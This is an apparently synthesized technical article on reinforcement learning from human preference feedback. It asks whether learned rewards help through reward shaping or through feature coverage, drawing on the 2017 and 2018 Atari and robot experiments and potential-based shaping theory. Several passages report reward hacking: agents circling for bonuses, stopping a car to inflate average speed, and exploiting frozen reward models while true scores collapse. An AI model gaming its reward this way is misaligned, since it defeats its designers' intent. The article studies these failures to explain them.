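# Reward shaping versus feature coverage in learning from human preference feedback

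## Learned rewards, hand-designed rewards and the two explanations

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's controller or a program that plays a video game, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number it receives after each step. In most applications, a person writes the formula or code that computes the reward, for instance a bonus for forward speed minus a penalty for energy use. In learning from human preference feedback, people instead compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network fitted to their choices supplies the reward.

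Researchers usually learn a reward from human comparisons because some goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A person can easily see whether a robot has done either job well, but could hardly express the difference as a function of the robot's sensor readings. To check that the method works, researchers often try it on tasks that already have a hand-designed reward. Somewhat oddly, the agent that learns from comparisons sometimes improves faster or ends up performing better than the agent trained on the hand-designed reward.

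One explanation is reward shaping, in which the learned reward rewards useful steps sooner and so guides the agent better towards the same goal. Christiano and colleagues suggested this when they saw the result in 2017. The rival explanation is feature coverage, in which the learned reward captures things that people care about and that the hand-designed reward leaves out. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) lists both advantages in a single sentence, describing learned rewards as dense (informative at most steps) and easy to align with human intent. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) credits Sorg with separating two roles of reward, which are to define the task and to lay the "bread crumbs" that let an agent learn it efficiently. Shaping changes only the bread crumbs, whereas feature coverage changes the task itself.

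### Learning a reward from comparisons

At each step the agent is in some state s, uses its policy to choose an action a, and arrives in a new state s′ with a reward r. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (at most 1) makes later rewards count for less. Because the agent maximises a sum, it can learn to accept a low reward now for larger rewards later, or to repeat a slightly rewarding step forever.

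The method of Christiano and colleagues trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, through three processes that run in parallel. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it towards higher predicted reward. The system picks pairs of segments of this behaviour and shows them to a person as clips of one or two seconds. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far. The contractors in these experiments took three to five seconds per pair on average and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task.

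Revising the reward changes the policy, which then behaves in new ways that also need judging. Labels are always scarce relative to the behaviour that could be judged. A store of 1,000 segments, for example, contains 499,500 possible pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which uses a vision-language model instead of a person to do the labelling, therefore sets a fixed budget of comparisons for each round, as is normal in the field. Christiano and colleagues used their budget on the pairs over which several separately fitted reward models disagreed most.

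Fitting a reward to choices requires an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write R(A) for the partial return of segment A, meaning the sum of the learned rewards of its steps. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

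Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Suppose the current reward model assigns 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 to the three steps of clip A, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to those of clip B. The partial returns are 2.0 and 1.0, a difference of 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is about 0.73.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly such predictions fit the answers. For each comparison, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. In the second case, the fitting procedure will lower the rewards in clip A and raise those in clip B. It chooses the reward model with the lowest total loss over all comparisons, usually with some guard against overfitting. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses the same summed rewards, formula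 and loss as the experiments on games and simulated robots that made them popular nine years earlier.

Labellers also sometimes press the wrong key, and a model that was nearly certain of the other answer then has a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.71.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' partial returns. Adding the same constant to every step changes no prediction if the clips are equally long, so comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. Anything that both clips contain in equal measure also cancels out. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, dispute the assumption that people judge by partial return. They argue that people judge by regret, or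 how far the choices in a clip fall short of the best available ones. If they are right, the fitted function already contains a judgement about long-run consequences, and an agent that treats it as a reward gets a great deal of guidance that nobody had to design.

### Three kinds of hand-designed reward

Researchers use "hand-designed reward" to mean a sparse success signal, the reward that comes with a benchmark, or a dense reward that an expert has tuned, so the claim that a learned reward "beat the hand-designed reward" can mean at least three things.

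A sparse success signal rewards the agent only when it achieves what the designer wants. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of a task is often sparse, and that agents often learn poorly from it. The paper's test task is a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many as possible of 200 steps without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The exact reward gives 1 for each step without hunger and nothing for drinking, so an agent that wanders to the water gets no sign that it has done something useful. An earlier study of a continuing version of the task found that a denser reward worked best: −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is only hungry, 1.0 when it is only thirsty, and 0.5 when it is neither. The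 small increase from −0.05 to −0.01 rewards a hungry agent for drinking.

Experts mostly design rewards by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same in all eight driving projects whose researchers described their process. Each team wrote a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms until the car drove acceptably.

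A benchmark reward is the one experimenters take as the true measure of success, and it may be sparse or dense. In the simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, it was a simple function of distances, positions and velocities.

A sparse reward is a much easier baseline to beat than a well-tuned dense one. Nearly any sensible dense reward should speed up learning relative to a sparse signal, so a win for the learned reward there is weak evidence that human judgement contributed anything beyond density. A well-tuned dense reward leaves much less room for a gain in speed because someone has already tuned it for speed. But hand-designed rewards may be badly tuned. When Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in the grid world, 53% wrote rewards whose best policies departed from the task, and 68% wrote rewards overfitted to their own choice of algorithm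 or settings. A reward tuned for one algorithm is a weaker baseline when reused with another, so beating it need not mean much.

### Speed, final performance and whose score

Learning speed is how much experience an agent needs to become good, and final performance is how good it is when it stops improving. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists the common ways to measure them. Time to threshold is the experience needed to reach a chosen level of performance. For example, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) counts training episodes until the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The area under the learning curve is the total reward earned during training. Asymptotic performance is the level at which the curve flattens.

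Each of these measures can mislead. The experimenter chooses the threshold, and a different threshold can change the result. The area under the curve mixes learning speed with final level in proportions that depend on the length of the run. A quick learner that levels off early is ahead in a short run but behind in a long one. It is often hard to tell whether a flat curve has finished rising, so much of what papers report as final performance is performance when the computing budget ran out.

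Both quantities also need a measure of "good", and the choice of measure determines what an experiment can find. Christiano and colleagues scored their agents on the benchmark reward, reasoning that if people's preferences follow some reward, an agent that satisfies those people should also score well on it. This is a fair test of whether the method recovers a known goal, but it doesn't test feature coverage, because the score leaves out any feature that the benchmark reward omits. Suppose a benchmark rewards a walking robot only for speed, but people also like a smooth gait. The learned reward may produce a robot that walks smoothly at 95% of the top speed, and the benchmark score will reflect only the 5% loss of speed.

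An agent that has found the best policy for the benchmark reward has the highest possible benchmark score. So if an agent trained on the learned reward scores higher than one trained on the benchmark reward, the latter must have stopped short of its optimum. The higher score is therefore evidence that the learned reward makes learning easier, whatever else it may contain. This argument assumes that training and scoring discount the future in the same way, which is not always true.

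An experimenter needs a measure independent of the hand-designed reward to see a gain from coverage. People can judge the final behaviour directly, or the experimenter can record separate quantities. For example, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an environment reward alone with the same reward plus a learned human term, and reports task and safety measures for both. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) scores the reward itself by how well it agrees with a person's ranking of different behaviours, and warns that the score is only as good as the person's stated preferences.

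### What shaping is

Reward shaping adds a term F to a reward r in order to make learning easier. The agent trains on r + F, but the experimenter still scores it on r. The best-known version is potential-based shaping, which replaces the reward for a step from s to s′ by

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ is any fixed function of the state. A designer would normally give high values of Φ to promising states. Take a corridor with the goal at one end, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, and set γ = 1. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 earns a bonus of −4 − (−5) = +1, and the step back costs 1. Pacing to and fro earns nothing, which gives some idea of why, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, this form of shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

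Bonuses of other forms do not have this guarantee. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports a similar, more recent case, in which a language model wrote a reward with a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step in a task about getting through a locked door. The agent walked in circles, earning a high reward but succeeding about 5% of the time. The same would happen in the corridor if the designer rewarded steps forward but did not penalize steps back.

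A subtler version of the mistake is to reward the agent for being in a good position, when the potential-based formula rewards only the change in position. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that blend the true reward with the value of a state (the best return obtainable from it) and constructs a case in which even a slight blend causes severely wrong behaviour. Rewards inferred from data can contain this blend as easily as rewards written by hand, so a learned reward that looks well shaped may specify a slightly different goal from the true reward.

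*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives perhaps the most useful intuition. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the return that will follow each action. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes exactly the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates already include the potential. This kind of shaping therefore gives the learner a head start, which matters less the longer it trains.

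Bahrpeyma objects to calling preference learning "shaping" at all. Shaping keeps a known reward r and adds something to it, whereas a reward learned from comparisons replaces r, usually because nobody could write r down. The objection seems right for practical applications. On a benchmark task, however, r exists and the experimenter hides it from the agent, so it makes sense to ask whether the learned reward has the same best policies as r but is easier to learn from. The learned reward need not resemble r for this to be true. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that a task typically has many rewards whose best policies perform equally well on it.

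### Coverage, data variation and weighting

A feature is any measurable property of behaviour that a reward could depend on, such as speed, smoothness or distance from an obstacle. Feature coverage is the extent to which a reward can respond to all the features that matter to the people judging. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the standard example of poor coverage. A designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot with only lava-free terrain in mind, so the reward has no term for lava. The robot later encounters lava and drives straight through it. Adjusting the terms Alice did write would not reliably prevent this.

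A reward model that takes camera images as input can in principle respond to anything visible in them, which makes the coverage explanation plausible. But a hand-designed reward can also depend on things that images don't show. For example, the standard robot benchmarks penalize the agent for large torques at its joints, and torque isn't visible in a video clip. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from their tasks for that reason.

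To respond correctly to a feature it can detect, a reward model also needs data variation, meaning that the compared clips differ in that feature independently of the others. If a reward gives smoothness the weight w, the Bradley-Terry formula contains w only multiplied by the difference in smoothness between the two clips. When that difference is zero in every pair, all values of w fit the labellers' answers equally well. When the smooth clips are always the slow ones too, the answers determine only some combination of the weights for smoothness and speed. Lava could be fully visible in a reward model's camera input, and the model could still have no usable weight for it because no labeller ever compared a clip with lava to one without.

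A third possible source of gains, often overlooked in discussions of shaping and coverage, is a better choice of weights or functional forms for the same features. For example, a penalty for speed can grow in proportion to speed or start only above a limit. Designers find it hard to guess weights, and comparisons may yield better ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish such errors from wrong or missing criteria in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards and scored them on the true one. In a traffic simulation, too small a penalty for changing lanes led to worse results on the true reward, but too small a penalty for acceleration did not. In a simulated epidemic, underweighting health did not worsen results, but leaving out the political cost of restrictions did. These results suggest that weighting errors sometimes matter, but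 an experimenter can't tell from the size of a gain whether it came from a new feature or a better weight on an old one.

### What each explanation predicts

If a learned reward helps only by shaping, the agent trained on it and the agent trained on the hand-designed reward have the same best policy, and the first reaches it sooner. The gap between their learning curves should be wide when the hand-designed reward is sparse and narrow when it is dense and well tuned, and it should close with enough training and exploration. People who watch the two fully trained agents should have no reason to prefer either.

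If learned rewards help because they cover more features, the finished agents should behave differently, the difference should show up in the omitted feature, and people should prefer the agent with the learned reward, regardless of benchmark score. Longer training should not remove this gap, and may widen it, because a stronger optimiser exploits an incomplete reward more thoroughly. Pan and colleagues saw this in the traffic simulation when they replaced commute time with average speed in the reward. Small policy networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway, but larger ones learned to stop it on the slip road, which kept the average speed high and left its passengers stranded.

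Better weighting would have nearly the same effects as better coverage: the final behaviour would differ, people would prefer it, and the advantage would not tend to fade. A lasting advantage can therefore rule out only pure shaping. To distinguish better weighting from better coverage, an experimenter could keep the features of the hand-designed reward and refit only their weights and functional form to the same human comparisons. If this closes the gap with the learned reward, the designer chose the right features but weighted or combined them poorly.

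The prediction that a shaping gain fades also depends on the learner eventually succeeding, and many do not. With a sparse reward and weak exploration, an agent may never reach the goal, so its learning curve stays at zero however long it trains. A learned reward that leads another agent to the goal then produces a large difference in final performance, even though both rewards define the same behavior as best. Less extreme cases are common because, as Taylor and Stone remark, learners that use neural networks or other approximations often have no guarantee of converging and can settle at different mediocre levels. A lasting gap in benchmark score can therefore come from shaping alone.

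One test would be to take the finished policy from the learned reward and continue training it on the hand-designed reward, with exploration switched on. If the behaviour does not change, the hand-designed reward probably favoured it all along and the agent originally trained on that reward failed to find it. If the behaviour changes while the hand-designed reward goes up, the best behaviour differs between the two rewards. The test needs several runs from different random starting points and equal effort in tuning both agents, because the differences being measured are often no larger than those between two runs of the same algorithm. Both requirements are among the conditions that Bahrpeyma sets for crediting any gain to a change of reward.

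## The 2017 and 2018 experiments on games and simulated robots

The shaping explanation began with three unexpected results in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. On simulated robots, training on a reward learned from synthetic labels worked slightly better than training on the benchmark reward. Human labels worked better than synthetic ones on a robot called Ant, and better than the game's own score in the driving game Enduro. The researchers had hidden the benchmark reward from the agent and hoped only to do nearly as well without it. They offered shaping as a likely reason for the results but ran no experiment to check.

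### Fifteen tasks with a hidden reward

Eight of the tasks used robots in a physics simulator, such as a one-legged hopper that should move to the right. For each robot, the researchers trained separate agents on 700 human comparisons, on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and on the benchmark reward. A program made each synthetic label by adding up the benchmark reward in each of two clips and picking the clip with the higher total. The other seven tasks were Atari games. People made 5,500 comparisons for each game, and the game score served as the benchmark reward.

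Each result for synthetic labels or the benchmark reward is an average of five runs on the robots and three on the games. Each result for human labels is a single run, which is thin evidence because reinforcement learning varies a great deal from run to run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents with identical settings and different random seeds, then split them into two groups of five. The learning curves of the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). The study used the same learning algorithm as the 2017 experiments, TRPO, and one of the same eight robots, HalfCheetah. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, an engineer's account of rebuilding the preference-learning system, describes a toy task on which settings that had worked once succeeded in only one of three repeat runs.

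The labellers also had less freedom than "human preferences" suggests, because their instructions mostly put the benchmark reward into words. For example, the cheetah robot should move right as fast as possible, and the tip of a robot arm should stay close to a red dot. Labellers were supposed to judge only what they saw happen in the clip and, for the games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. They therefore had little opportunity to express preferences about features that the benchmark reward omits. For two of the robots, one of the researchers did the labelling.

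Christiano and colleagues removed other sources of information about the task. Many test environments end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, and an agent can learn from this even if its reward is useless. With a constant positive reward at every step, a robot does best to stay on its feet, and with a constant negative reward it does best to fall over at once. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a learned reward, so with such endings in place an arbitrary constant could help the agent or ruin its performance. The researchers therefore replaced the endings in the robot tasks with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from labels, and they hid deaths and game endings from the Atari agents. They also blacked out the score on the screen and, in Enduro, the speedometer.

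### The slight gain with synthetic labels

With 700 labels, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the benchmark reward, but their results varied more between runs. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than those agents, "perhaps because the learned reward function is slightly better shaped". The paper's suggested explanation was that the reward model gives positive reward to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward.

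Feature coverage can't explain this gain, because the program labels clips using only the benchmark reward, so the labels carry no information about anything else people might care about. Human foresight can't explain it either, because the program adds up the rewards in each clip without considering what might happen afterward. One referee of the paper by Christiano and colleagues suspected that people do judge a clip by something like its long-run value, which would give the learned reward a helpful shape, and Knox and colleagues later developed a theory along these lines.

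Any shaping must therefore come from fitting the reward model. A label indicates only which of two clips has the higher total reward over 15 to 60 steps, so the model must infer which steps account for the difference. It may assign some reward to steps that only led up to the rewarded ones. This could help a great deal when rewards are rare, but the benchmark reward for these robots was already dense, which left less to improve.

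The NIPS version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues adds two possible sources of gain that involve neither shaping nor coverage, the scale of the rewards and the use of an entropy bonus. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for varying its actions, which makes it explore more. The researchers added one when they trained on the learned reward, because a changing reward calls for more exploration, but they do not describe adding one for the agents trained on the benchmark reward. They also rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1. Henderson and colleagues found that multiplying a reward by a constant can change results greatly, although the effect was inconsistent and they used a different algorithm.

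One of the paper's experiments makes the scale explanation more plausible. The researchers fitted some reward models to the exact total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though exact totals contain more information. The researchers thought this was because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. Both methods can spread credit across the steps of a clip, so credit-spreading alone doesn't account for the difference. Another referee called the paper's explanation of the synthetic-label gain unsatisfying and wanted a more rigorous analysis. A simple check would have been to train on the benchmark reward with the same rescaling and entropy bonus. Without that check, the gain is weak evidence for shaping, especially as it was small and came from five runs per task.

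### Ant and the instruction to stand upright

Human labels usually did slightly worse than synthetic ones on the simulated robots, but they did significantly better on Ant, a four-legged robot that should run to the right. This was apparently because the instructions told labellers to favour a robot that was standing upright, which the paper described as useful reward shaping. The paper added that the benchmark reward already contained a similar bonus, but that it was less useful.

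The two versions of the bonus probably differed in form. Farama, the organisation that now maintains the environment, documents a fixed bonus for every step on which the robot is "healthy", which its *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* defines as having a height between a lower and an upper limit. If the 2017 version worked in the same way, a fallen robot that raised itself halfway to the lower limit earned no bonus. The labellers' instructions were more graded. Standing upright came first, a robot that failed to stand was rated better the higher its centre was, and speed only broke ties. The instructions also gave posture absolute priority over speed, whereas enough speed can make up for a lost bonus when the reward is a sum of terms.

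On this reading, the labels changed the weight and functional form of a feature that the benchmark reward already included, so they improved weighting rather than coverage. But a robot lying on its back might still have its centre at a permitted height, in which case "upright" would be a new feature. Either way, the researchers scored the robot on the benchmark reward, so the human labels must have helped it earn more of that reward than the synthetic labels did. It is fair to call this effect "shaping", even though the instruction changed what the reward favoured.

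The Ant result is weaker evidence about human judgement than it first appears. The researchers came up with the upright rule, and the labellers applied it. An engineer could have coded the same rule as a bonus that rises steadily with height and outweighs speed. Testing that bonus would have shown whether the comparisons contributed anything beyond a better design idea. The result also compares one run with an average of five.

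### Enduro and the choice of algorithm

In Enduro, the player steers a racing car and tries to overtake others. The researchers used a variant of A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and relies on random variation in its actions to discover new behaviour. Random steering hardly ever gets past another car, so A3C learned little from the game score. It did no better with synthetic labels, which depend on the same score. But human labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, "essentially shaping the reward", and the agent trained on their labels did far better. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described this agent's results as superhuman.

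Of the three results, this one supports shaping best. The instructions told labellers to pass as many cars as possible and not to be passed, but didn't mention partial progress, so the hints came from the labellers themselves. The people and the program also labelled for the same algorithm, so the labels are the obvious difference. Having only a single run is less worrying here than on Ant because the alternative was total failure. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a score of −82.5 on Enduro for A3C trained on the game score, and an algorithm that does that badly rarely succeeds by luck.

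But the baseline was very weak. The same table lists scores of 475.6 for DQN, an older algorithm that estimates the return following each action, and 1,216.6 and 2,077.4 for two improved versions of it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, in brackets, that their human-trained agent was only comparable to DQN. In a follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained an improved DQN on 6,800 synthetic labels and reached about 1,600 points, whereas A3C had scored 0 with 5,500 synthetic labels.

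So the game score contained enough information to learn Enduro, but A3C explored too poorly to use it. Either human hints or a different algorithm could make up for the poor exploration. This is what we should expect of a gain from shaping, and it means that the size of the gain depends as much on A3C as on the labellers. In other games the order of the algorithms reversed. With synthetic labels, A3C scored 10,000 on Beamrider, a shooting game, and the improved DQN only 3,000 to 4,000.

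### Where the learned rewards fell short

Enduro was the exception among the seven games. On most of them, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Agents trained on synthetic labels came close to those trained on the game score on Beamrider and Pong. They reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders or Breakout. On Breakout, the agent typically scored 20 points, or 50 with enough labels. With human labels, the Qbert agent failed to get past the first level. The researchers suspected that clips of a second or two were too confusing to judge. Leike and colleagues wrote that on Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all".

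Human labels beat synthetic ones in only one game out of seven, which suggests that people did not reliably give better-shaped rewards than the games' designers did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of the same work, attributes the occasional wins to people shaping the reward better than whoever wrote it.

One failure occurred when the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout it. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and hardly any won ones. The reward model lacked variation in its data, not feature coverage. Leike and colleagues explain that a reward model without fresh labels must extrapolate to new situations, and that the agent then seeks out those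 where the reward estimate is too high.

### A backflip with no benchmark

The researchers also taught some behaviours for which no benchmark reward existed, labelling the comparisons themselves. With about 900 comparisons, the hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. The labelling took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. With 800 comparisons, the cheetah robot learned to run on one leg, and with about 1,300, a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

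For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It worked, but OpenAI described the result as "a lot less elegant". The published code multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height, backward movement and the effort of the joints. It has no term for landing upright or moving gracefully. Feature coverage is a natural explanation here, unlike on the benchmark tasks, because both robots managed to flip but differed in how they did it.

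The evidence is only an anecdote, though. The team that judged which flip looked better had also supplied the preferences used to train one of the robots, and a few more hours of work might have improved the formula.

### The 2018 follow-up

Ibarz and colleagues extended the method and tested it on nine Atari games. Their agents first imitated recorded games by a human player, then improved by training for 50 million steps on a reward learned from up to 6,800 labels. Most experiments used synthetic labels and three runs. Experiments with human labels again had a single run in each setting.

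The paper's appendix compares training on the learned reward with training on the game score. For this comparison, the reward was learned from synthetic labels and some automatic labels that ranked any clip of the human player above a clip of the agent's early play.

| Game | Trained on the learned reward | Trained on the game score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
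| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the game score beat training on the learned reward in seven of the nine games, often by a wide margin. In the published reviews (NIPS, 2018), one referee argued that training on the true reward was the proper comparison if synthetic labels merely passed that reward on. The reply was, in effect, that this comparison is unfair because the agent received feedback on less than 1% of its steps. Both points are reasonable. The table shows that any guidance the learned reward added through shaping was usually worth less than the information it lost.

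Some of the loss came from removing episode endings. In Seaquest, a submarine must surface for air or the game ends. The agent never learned to surface, because the penalty that replaced the end of the game was smaller than the reward it gained from the extra time spent shooting. Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly. When a clip worth 10 points is compared with a better one, the label is the same whether the better clip is worth 11 points or 100.

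The two wins for the learned reward need separate explanations. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, preference labels seriously hurt performance unless the researchers added the automatic labels. The recordings of the human player therefore probably explain the win, and they contain guidance that the game score does not. In Pong, the agent scored 19 out of a maximum of 21 even without any recordings. Feature coverage can't explain that result, because those labels came from the game score alone. The cause could be shaping, or some difference in set-up from the earlier study where the figure of 11 came from.

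### When human shaping goes wrong

Ibarz and colleagues expected human labels to be most useful in games that are hard to explore, where a person could encourage promising directions. Human labels beat synthetic ones only on Beamrider, which they attributed to implicit shaping. In most games both kinds of label did about equally well, and on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge human labels did clearly worse.

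The labellers had tried to shape the reward in those three games too. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a dangerous temple, the labeller penalized deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. The authors call such traps "reward pits". The simulated bicycle that rode in circles had a similar problem.

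Careless labelling was not the main cause. The labellers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs, and when the researchers added errors at similar rates to synthetic labels, only performance on Montezuma's Revenge dropped much. The labeller marked down deaths, which added a feature that the score leaves out, but because the experiment was judged by game score, the result could only count as a failure. The labeller would probably also have called it a failure in this case, since a player who never explores is of little use.

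In the follow-up, the researchers also froze the reward model from their most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They reasoned that a finished reward model should be easier to learn from than one that was still changing. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than the agents that had trained while labels were still coming in. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. During normal training, labellers can mark down an exploit soon after it appears, but they can't correct a frozen model.

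This counts against the idea that the reward model becomes a generally better guide to the game, although the researchers compared scores after 50 million steps and could have missed faster learning early on. They traced some of the exploits to timing. The learned reward usually followed the game score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. The shaping that Christiano and colleagues had proposed depends on the same short-term mismatch, since it works by rewarding the steps before a success.

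## Theory of shaping: what comparisons reveal and why it speeds learning

Christiano and colleagues guessed in 2017 that their learned rewards were better shaped than the benchmark rewards. If they were right, the shaping must have come from the labels or the fitting, and it must have made learning easier without changing which policies are best. A corridor of four squares shows how both can happen.

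### Why potential-based shaping preserves the best policies

The goal is on the fourth square. The agent can step forward or back, each step earns −1, the episode ends at the goal, and there is no discounting. The value of a square, V*, is the best return the agent can still get from it, so the four values are, in order, −3, −2, −1 and 0.

The benchmark reward is the same in both directions, so the agent can't tell from a single reward which way to go. It has to reach the goal by luck and then work backwards from there over several episodes. With V* as the potential, the step from the first square to the second earns −1 + (−2) − (−3) = 0, as does every other forward step. A step back from the second or third square earns −2, so even an agent that maximized only its next reward would walk straight to the goal.

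The last column of the table uses a deliberately bad potential, which falls as the agent approaches the goal and returns to 0 at the goal.

| Behaviour | Benchmark reward | Potential −3, −2, −1, 0 | Potential 0, −1, −2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from square 1 to 2, or from 2 to 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Step from square 3 to the goal | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Step back from square 3 or 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Whole walk, direct | −3 | 0 | −3 |
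| Whole walk, with one step back on the way | −5 | −2 | −5 |

The direct walk beats the walk with a detour by 2 in every column. To see why, add up the shaping terms along a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the next, the two terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets Φ to 0 in every end state. Either way, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, whatever the agent does. The returns of all policies from a given starting state change by the same amount, so shaping doesn't change which policies are best.

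The condition on end states matters. Suppose the first square also has a trapdoor that ends the episode with a reward of −10. If a designer gave the trapdoor a potential of 20 and used V* elsewhere, falling through it would give a shaped reward of −10 + 20 − (−3) = 13, compared with 0 for walking to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As Bahrpeyma restates it, potential-based shaping is the only change to a reward that is safe without further assumptions about the environment or the reward, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it.

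None of this guarantees faster learning. With the bad potential, the best policy is still to walk to the goal, but every forward step except the last gives a reward of −2, while stepping back gives 0. A short-sighted agent would do worse than with no shaping. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* treats preserving the best policies and guiding the learner as separate properties. The thesis argues that potential-based shaping guides the learner best when the potential matches V*, but concedes that it is hard to quantify how informative a reward is.

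A designer seldom knows V*, because knowing it amounts to having solved the task. But people who watch clips of a task they understand may have a fair idea of which situations are promising. If their choices between clips reflect that idea, a reward fitted to those choices could reflect it too.

### What comparisons leave open

Suppose first that labellers judge by partial return, as the standard method assumes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward would then leave every comparison the same. No amount of comparison data can reveal such a change, so the fitted reward may include it.

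The answer depends on what the labellers compare. If they compare fragments, meaning stretches of behaviour that can start anywhere and have any length, their choices determine the reward of every step, so any shaping would change the choices we expect. For example, labellers might compare a step forward with a step back, both from the second square of the corridor. Under the benchmark reward each step earns −1, so labellers should split evenly. Under the reward shaped by V*, the forward step earns 2 more than the backward step and should be chosen 88% of the time. An even split therefore rules out the shaped reward.

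If labellers compare only whole runs from the start, and the potential is the same in all starting states, their choices cannot determine potential-based shaping. The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, so shaping changes the return of both runs by the same −Φ(s₀), which drops out of the comparison. In the corridor, labellers should prefer the direct walk to the walk with a detour 88% of the time under all three rewards in the table.

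The helpful potential and the harmful one fit comparisons of whole runs equally well, so the labels can't be used to tell them apart. The network and the fitting procedure determine which one the agent gets, so the freedom in the choice of potential is not in itself a benefit.

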